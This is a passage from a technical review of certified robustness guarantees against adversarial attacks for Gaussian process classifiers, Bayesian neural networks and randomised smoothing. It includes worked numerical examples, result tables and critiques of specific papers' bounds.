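| Spam | 57 | Over 85 | 1 | 1 |
| Forged banknotes | 4 | – | 2 | 1 |

The classifiers were trained on 100 points, or 50 for the synthetic clusters. The GP figures for digits, credit and banknotes hold only at some length-scales. Logistic regression was also less accurate on the digits, at about 70%.

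If anything, the comparison understates the GP classifier's robustness. The method gives only a lower bound on the number of features that must change, and the true number may be higher. For a linear classifier, adding up the largest weights gives the exact number, because a feature that runs from 0 to 1 can change the latent value by exactly the size of its weight.

Neither classifier had any protection on spam. Smith and colleagues suspect that some data have a structure that makes protection difficult. Grosse and colleagues' attacks had also been unusually effective on spam.

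### How close attacks came

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the minimum number of features an attacker must change. Smith and colleagues' attack on images of 0s and 1s sometimes needed only five pixels. The adversarial bound for the same classifier was three, so the true minimum is three, four or five.

On the synthetic clusters, a brute-force search found that changing one feature could shift the latent mean by 0.144. The method's bound was 0.220, which is about 50% higher but well below the gap of 0.321.

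For the credit data, Smith and colleagues tested sparse classifiers with different numbers of inducing points on five million pairs of inputs that differed in one, two or three features.

| Inducing points | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Limit for one feature | Adversarial bound | Features needed in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 82 | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 | 1 |
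| 8 | 82 | 1.44 | 23.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 1.33 | 70.8 | 1 | 1 |

In every row but the top one, the bound equals the number of features the search needed, so it could not be higher. The classifiers with six or more inducing points really were vulnerable to a change in one feature.

The limit of 70.8 in the last row is 53 times the gap and probably far above any change a real input could produce. Like separate limits on each kernel value, the method loses much of the cancellation between large weights of opposite sign. This did not change the answer here, but on other data it could prevent the method from certifying a classifier that is robust.

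### Enlarging the guarantee

A designer can adjust the length-scale to obtain a larger bound. On most datasets, longer length-scales gave stronger guarantees because they make the latent mean flatter, so each feature has less effect. The table shows results for full-size images of 0s and 1s, using 475 pixels, 1,000 training images and four inducing points.

| Length-scale | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Pixels an attacker must change |
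|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 10.0 | 100 | 4.9 | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0 | 2.5 | 58 |

At a length-scale of 10, the attacker has to change at least 16% of the pixels, and the classifier makes no errors on the test images. But 0s and 1s are easy to tell apart, and the result depends heavily on the settings. The classifier that an attacker could fool by changing five pixels also separated 0s from 1s, but it had a length-scale of 4 and a signal variance of 202. According to the preprint, these values came from maximising the likelihood. This is the usual way to choose a kernel's parameters, and it can leave a classifier with little protection.

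On harder tasks, a long length-scale reduces accuracy. The classifier for 3s and 5s was over 80% accurate with a length-scale of 2, but 68.5% accurate in a run with a length-scale of 4. The synthetic clusters showed a similar trade-off. For the banknotes, however, the shortest length-scale gave better accuracy and a stronger guarantee than medium ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that with a short length-scale, changing one feature takes the input too far from the training data for the classifier to be confidently wrong.

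The method changes the training data only by replacing it with inducing points. Fewer points mean fewer terms to bound, and the points can lie further apart, which makes the latent mean less steep. With 1,000 training images of 3s and 5s, two inducing points gave a guarantee that covered changes to three pixels, at 78% accuracy. Five inducing points raised accuracy above 90%, but the guarantee covered only two pixels. On the credit data, going from ten inducing points to four doubled the guarantee and lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

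This did not work for separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which needs a more complicated boundary. In that task, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the largest number tested. Smith and colleagues think the placement of the points may be partly responsible, and propose choosing their positions for robustness as well as fit.

### Other kernels

The derivation relies on splitting the kernel into one factor per feature, which most other kernels do not allow. Smith and colleagues extend the method to such a kernel by bounding it above and below with two weighted sums of RBF kernels with different length-scales. These bounds hold at every distance that occurs in the domain, and the rest of the method then works as before. The extension requires a kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs.

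Smith and colleagues tested this on the exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ) for inputs at distance r, by approximating it with seven RBF kernels, which can make the computation take up to seven times as long. On small digit images with 35 pixels, accuracy was similar, at 74% with the RBF kernel and 76.5% with the exponential one. With the RBF kernel, changing one pixel could shift the latent mean by at most 1.88, less than the gap of 2.44, so an attacker needed to change at least two pixels. With the exponential kernel, the limit was 5.74 and the gap 3.18, so the bound could not rule out a one-pixel attack. The approximation partly explains the higher limit, but they suspect that the main cause is the exponential kernel's rougher latent mean, which has steeper slopes.

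### Only the latent mean, and only two classes

Blaas and colleagues objected that the adversarial bound covers only two-class problems and the l0 norm, and does not account for uncertainty, which is the main reason to use a GP. Patanè and colleagues repeat the objection, and their certificates have none of these limits.

Ignoring the variance leaves the guarantee valid, though weaker than it could be. Smith and colleagues point out that variance only moves the class probability towards one half. With the probit link, a class probability of 95% requires a latent mean of 1.64 if the variance is 0, and 2.33 if it is 1. For 5%, the corresponding means are −1.64 and −2.33. An attacker who wants to go from 5% to 95% must therefore change the latent mean by at least 3.29, and any variance increases that distance.

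They say that every change in the prediction is smaller when the variance is included, which is slightly too general. Two inputs with the same non-zero latent mean but different variances have different class probabilities, so the prediction can change when the mean does not. But such a change never moves the probability across one half, so it cannot produce a confident misclassification.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that using the variance would help much, because an RBF classifier is usually already unconfident where its variance is high. Attacks that keep the latent variance low support this view. Leaving the variance out also lets the method work for any classifier whose score is a weighted sum of RBF kernels, including SVMs with an RBF kernel.

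Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to two classes is a limitation. With several classes, a class's latent mean can rise while its probability falls, because another class's latent mean rises more. They suggest bounding every latent function in each slice and then bounding the resulting probabilities, which might also let the bound account for the variance, but they leave this to future work. A defender could instead train one two-class classifier per class. Going from a confident 3 to a confident 5 would then mean crossing the gap of both the classifier for 3s and the one for 5s, so the larger of the two bounds would apply.

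### Whole-domain guarantees for neural networks

In 2023, Smith and colleagues wrote that no other practical bounds for the whole domain existed for any non-trivial classifier. Researchers have since developed some for neural networks. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) measure confidence by how far the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's, and look for the lowest confidence above which a given kind of change can never flip the label. For a network that reads digits, they found the exact confidence above which blacking out a 3-by-3 square in the centre of an image can't turn a 2 into a 3. This attack also changes few features, but it fixes in advance which pixels change and to what value.

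*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise requires a confident prediction only at the starting input, so an attack that ends in an uncertain prediction still counts as a failure. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict because a system can refer low-confidence predictions to a person. Like Smith and colleagues, they require confident predictions at both the starting input and the attacked one.

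The tool follows two nearby inputs through the network together and bounds how much their outputs can differ. It handles networks with up to 500 hidden units in a layer, or six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 features. The earlier method handled 15 units. The bound covers small changes to all features at once, but not a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

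## Guarantees stated as probabilities

The certificates covered so far are deterministic. Patanè and colleagues prove that a decision holds throughout a box, and Smith and colleagues bound how far changes to a few features can move the latent mean anywhere in the input space. Both results concern the prediction after averaging over all latent functions. Other guarantees include a probability, which can be the probability of different things.

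| Guarantee | What varies at random |
|---|---|
| The averaged decision is the same at every input in the region | Nothing |
| A function drawn from the posterior rarely changes much in the region | The latent function |
| An estimate of robustness is correct with high confidence | The samples behind the estimate |

In the two-point model, with training points at −1 and +1, the averaged decision is +1 at every input from 0.1 to 0.9, but many individual functions drawn from the posterior are negative in that range. At 0.1, the latent mean is 0.125 and the latent standard deviation is 0.63, so 42% of the functions are negative there. Even at 0.5, 12% are negative.

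If a drawn function stays positive throughout a region with probability above one half, the latent mean is also positive throughout the region, because a Gaussian variable that is positive with probability above one half has a positive mean. The averaged decision is then certain to hold across the region. The example shows that the converse is false.

A defender might care about individual functions because the deployed system is itself a single draw, such as one network sampled from a Bayesian neural network (BNN), or because the defender regards the true function as a draw from the posterior. In the second case, the probability describes whether the correct label changes within the region.

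### The chance that a drawn function drops

Cardelli and colleagues start from an input x in a region T, choose a drop δ, and bound the probability

P( f(x) − f(x′) > δ for at least one x′ in T )

A second version counts changes in both directions and adds them up over several outputs.

This probability covers a drop anywhere in the region, so it is larger than the probability of a drop at any single input. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of ten independent inputs, each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. A box contains infinitely many inputs, but neighbouring values of a GP are strongly correlated, so the probability that all of them are safe need not be zero.

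No general formula gives the distribution of the largest value of a GP over a region, so the method uses two inequalities. It first splits the drop into the change in the latent mean and a random part g(x′) with mean zero. The Borell–TIS inequality limits how far the largest value of g can rise above its own average E:

P( largest g > E + u ) ≤ exp(−u²/2ξ)

Here ξ is the largest variance of g in the region. Once E is subtracted, the maximum of g over infinitely many inputs is about as unlikely to be extreme as a single Gaussian value with variance ξ.

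Dudley's entropy integral supplies an upper limit B on the unknown average E. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of f(x₁) − f(x₂), then counts how many balls of each size it takes to cover the region. For a cube with d features and side D,

B = 12 ∫ √( d × ln(1 + √d K D/z) ) dz

The integral runs from 0 to half the largest such distance in the region, and K limits how fast this distance grows with the ordinary distance between inputs. If M is the largest drop in the latent mean and η = δ − M − B is positive, the probability is at most exp(−η²/2ξ). If η is not positive, the theorem gives no bound. M and ξ are computed from the same lines that bound the kernel in deterministic certificates.

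The result is very loose for the two-point model. For a starting point of 0.5 in the box [0.3, 0.7], M is 0.21 and B is about 2.4, so the theorem applies only to drops larger than about 2.7. The latent mean at 0.5 is 0.578, so a drop of 0.578 would take a typical function to zero. Such a drop is rare. Even at 0.3, where the mean is lowest, its probability is about 0.3%. B causes nearly all of the looseness, and it also tends to grow with the number of features. The preprint calls the upper bounds "tight", but the word does not appear in the abstract that Cardelli and colleagues published in 2019.

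### What the bound showed in practice

Cardelli and colleagues first tested the bound on a regression model with two inputs and 128 training samples from a noisy quadratic function. They compared two boxes that extended 0.1 in each direction. One surrounded the origin, where the latent mean is nearly flat and the variance changes little. The other surrounded (3, 3), where the mean is steep and the variance is high. For drops between 0 and 0.2, the bound was consistently higher for the box around (3, 3).

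They also drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each at 2,025 grid points in the box. The resulting estimate tends to be too low because a function can drop between grid points. The bound was closer to the estimate at the origin than at (3, 3), as expected if high variance loosens the bound.

The second experiment used MNIST digits and the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. The labels were regression targets, and test accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. Most of the analysis used 1,000 training images and the kernel for two hidden layers. Cardelli and colleagues selected 14 distinctive patches in three test images and bounded the chance of a drop when only the pixels in one patch could change.

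Most patches had similar bounds when each pixel could change by up to 0.05. Raising the limit to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and barely affected it for others, and it changed which patches looked most robust. Robustness at one perturbation size may therefore be a poor predictor of robustness at another. The patches that the selection algorithm ranked as most prominent were not clearly the most or least robust. Checking these bounds by sampling was infeasible because a fine grid over so many pixels would be far too large.

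They also asked whether a threshold on the variance could detect attacks. For one patch in each image, they divided the highest latent variance within the box by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, but fell quickly and then levelled off as the number of layers rose from one to ten. They concluded that more data may help such a defence and that deeper architectures may undermine it.

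The ratio is weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion. A high ratio shows that the box contains an input with high variance, but an attacker can choose a different input. The high-confidence-low-uncertainty attack searches for inputs where the variance has not risen.

### The chance that an attack succeeds

Maeshima and Otsuka bound a simpler probability, the chance that a sampled function has the wrong sign at the one input the attacker has produced. Their bound depends on the length of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training points with different labels, but not on how the other data are distributed.

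The calculation treats these two points as the whole training set. Suppose an attacker starts at the point with class +1 and moves towards the other. The two-point posterior gives a latent mean m and a latent variance v at the attacked input. The chance of a negative value is Φ(−m/√v), and as long as m is positive, a standard inequality for Gaussian tails gives

chance of success ≤ ½ exp(−m²/2v)

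Suppose a Gaussian process classifier has one training point of class +1 at 0 and one of class −1 at 2, with an RBF kernel, length-scale 1 and no noise. An attacker moves the input from 0 to 0.5, where the latent mean is 0.645 and the variance is 0.178. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.063. The bound is 0.156, which is valid but about two and a half times the actual probability. If the class −1 point were at 1 instead, the attack would end halfway between the two training points, and the probability and the bound would both be one half.

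An ordinary GP classifier would resist this attack because its latent mean is positive at every input below 1, so it always classifies 0.5 as +1. The 6.3% applies only to a classifier that draws one function and classifies by its sign.

Extending the bound to a full training set requires assuming that the other training points do not make the attack more likely to succeed than the closest pair alone would. This assumption can fail. Adding a point of class +1 at 4 leaves the closest distance at 2 but raises the chance of success from 0.063 to 0.073, which is still below the bound. If the new point is placed at 2.5 instead, the chance of success at the input 0.5 rises to 0.65, because the latent mean must climb from −1 to +1 within half a unit, and the weights needed for this pull it down to −0.15 at that input.

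In that last case, the closest pair is at 2 and 2.5, and a perturbation of 0.5 could move one point onto the other, so no useful bound could exist for an attack of that length. The example still shows that training points far from the attack can determine its outcome. Another gap in the proof is that one of its lemmas assumes the attacked input is less similar to its starting point than the other training point is, when the reverse is true in a small attack.

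Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on ImageNet photographs with the straight-line attack described earlier. They conclude that the results agree with the theory and that changing the kernel's parameters changes the bound. Their figures do not fit the kernel formula as printed, but fit better if its second parameter is read as a length-scale.

On that reading, the bound is almost uninformative at their settings. With a length-scale of 5 and a perturbation of length 10, the kernel value between the original and the attacked photograph is 0.135. The nearest photograph of the other class is too far away to have any real influence, so the latent mean is 0.135, the variance is 0.98 and the bound is 0.495, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. A length-scale of about 23 would lower the bound to 0.05, but might also make the classifier less accurate.

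### Counting safe networks

Researchers have asked the same question about BNNs, where the random object is a set of weights instead of a latent function. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) considers the probability that a network drawn from the posterior keeps its output within a safe set for every input in a region. Its two algorithms search for sets of weights that are safe throughout the region and add up their posterior probability. The total is a lower bound on the true probability because the search may miss some safe weights. These bounds are provably tighter than those of earlier sampling-based methods.

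A high share of safe networks does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is safe. If 90% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.46 and the decision is wrong. A majority vote among the networks would be safe in this case.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the usual option for models too large to bound analytically. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed decision cannot change within an l2 distance of

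R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

because the noise around two nearby inputs overlaps so heavily that the votes can't differ much. The defender estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit, so a certificate can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report a certified accuracy of 56.08% on ImageNet, which is the share of images with both a correct label and a certificate. This was for a radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 runs of the network per image.

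A radius of 0.14 is small. Turning one black pixel white in a colour image changes three values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, or about twelve times the radius. For standard smoothing with the same σ, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 34.6% at 1.0, taking about two minutes per image. Removing the noise with an image-generating diffusion model before classification helps considerably. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists 67.0% at a radius of 1.0 for one such method from 2022, which takes about 36 minutes per image.

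Smoothing also works on a GP classifier, but it does not account for the latent variance. In the two-point model, the decision is +1 for every positive input, so a noisy copy of x gets that label with probability Φ(x/σ). The radius is exactly x, the true distance to the decision boundary. At x = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, 84% of the copies are labelled +1. With 2,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius would be about 0.45. Doubling the latent variance everywhere would change none of these numbers. A defender could make the radius depend on the variance by drawing a new latent function for each noisy copy, since the theorem also covers classifiers with random outputs. High variance would then make the labels more evenly split and shrink the radius.

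Lin and colleagues use a form of posterior uncertainty. They put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of the network's last layer and approximate the rest of the network by a linear function around the input. Together these give an approximate distribution over class probabilities, from which they draw the votes without running the network on noisy copies of the input. This reduces the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8.

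Their certified accuracies are far higher than those of ordinary smoothing, but appear to apply to the approximation, not the smoothed network. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of only 8.4% at radius zero, while they reported 85.4% for their method. The confidence limit accounts for the random draws from the approximate distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes.

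*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) also uses variance in its certificate. If the model's output has variance C when noise is added to the input, the smoothed output changes by less than ε within a distance of σ√ln(1 + ε²/C). C measures how sensitive the prediction is to the input, and it can be low where latent variance is high. Far from the data, where latent variance is highest, the latent mean of an RBF model is flat, so C is close to zero and the certified radius is large.

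A certificate's confidence can also refer to the data instead of the noise. The certificates in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* hold with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training set, and they bound the average loss under attack, not the change at a particular input. Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise relax smoothing to a guarantee averaged over inputs. They calibrate a test on unlabelled examples so that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs pass it even though an attack has flipped their label. The test needs one run of the network and approved 56.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing.

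That average applies when the original inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. An attacker who can choose the starting image could favor images on which the fast test fails, and would then succeed much more often than 5% of the time.
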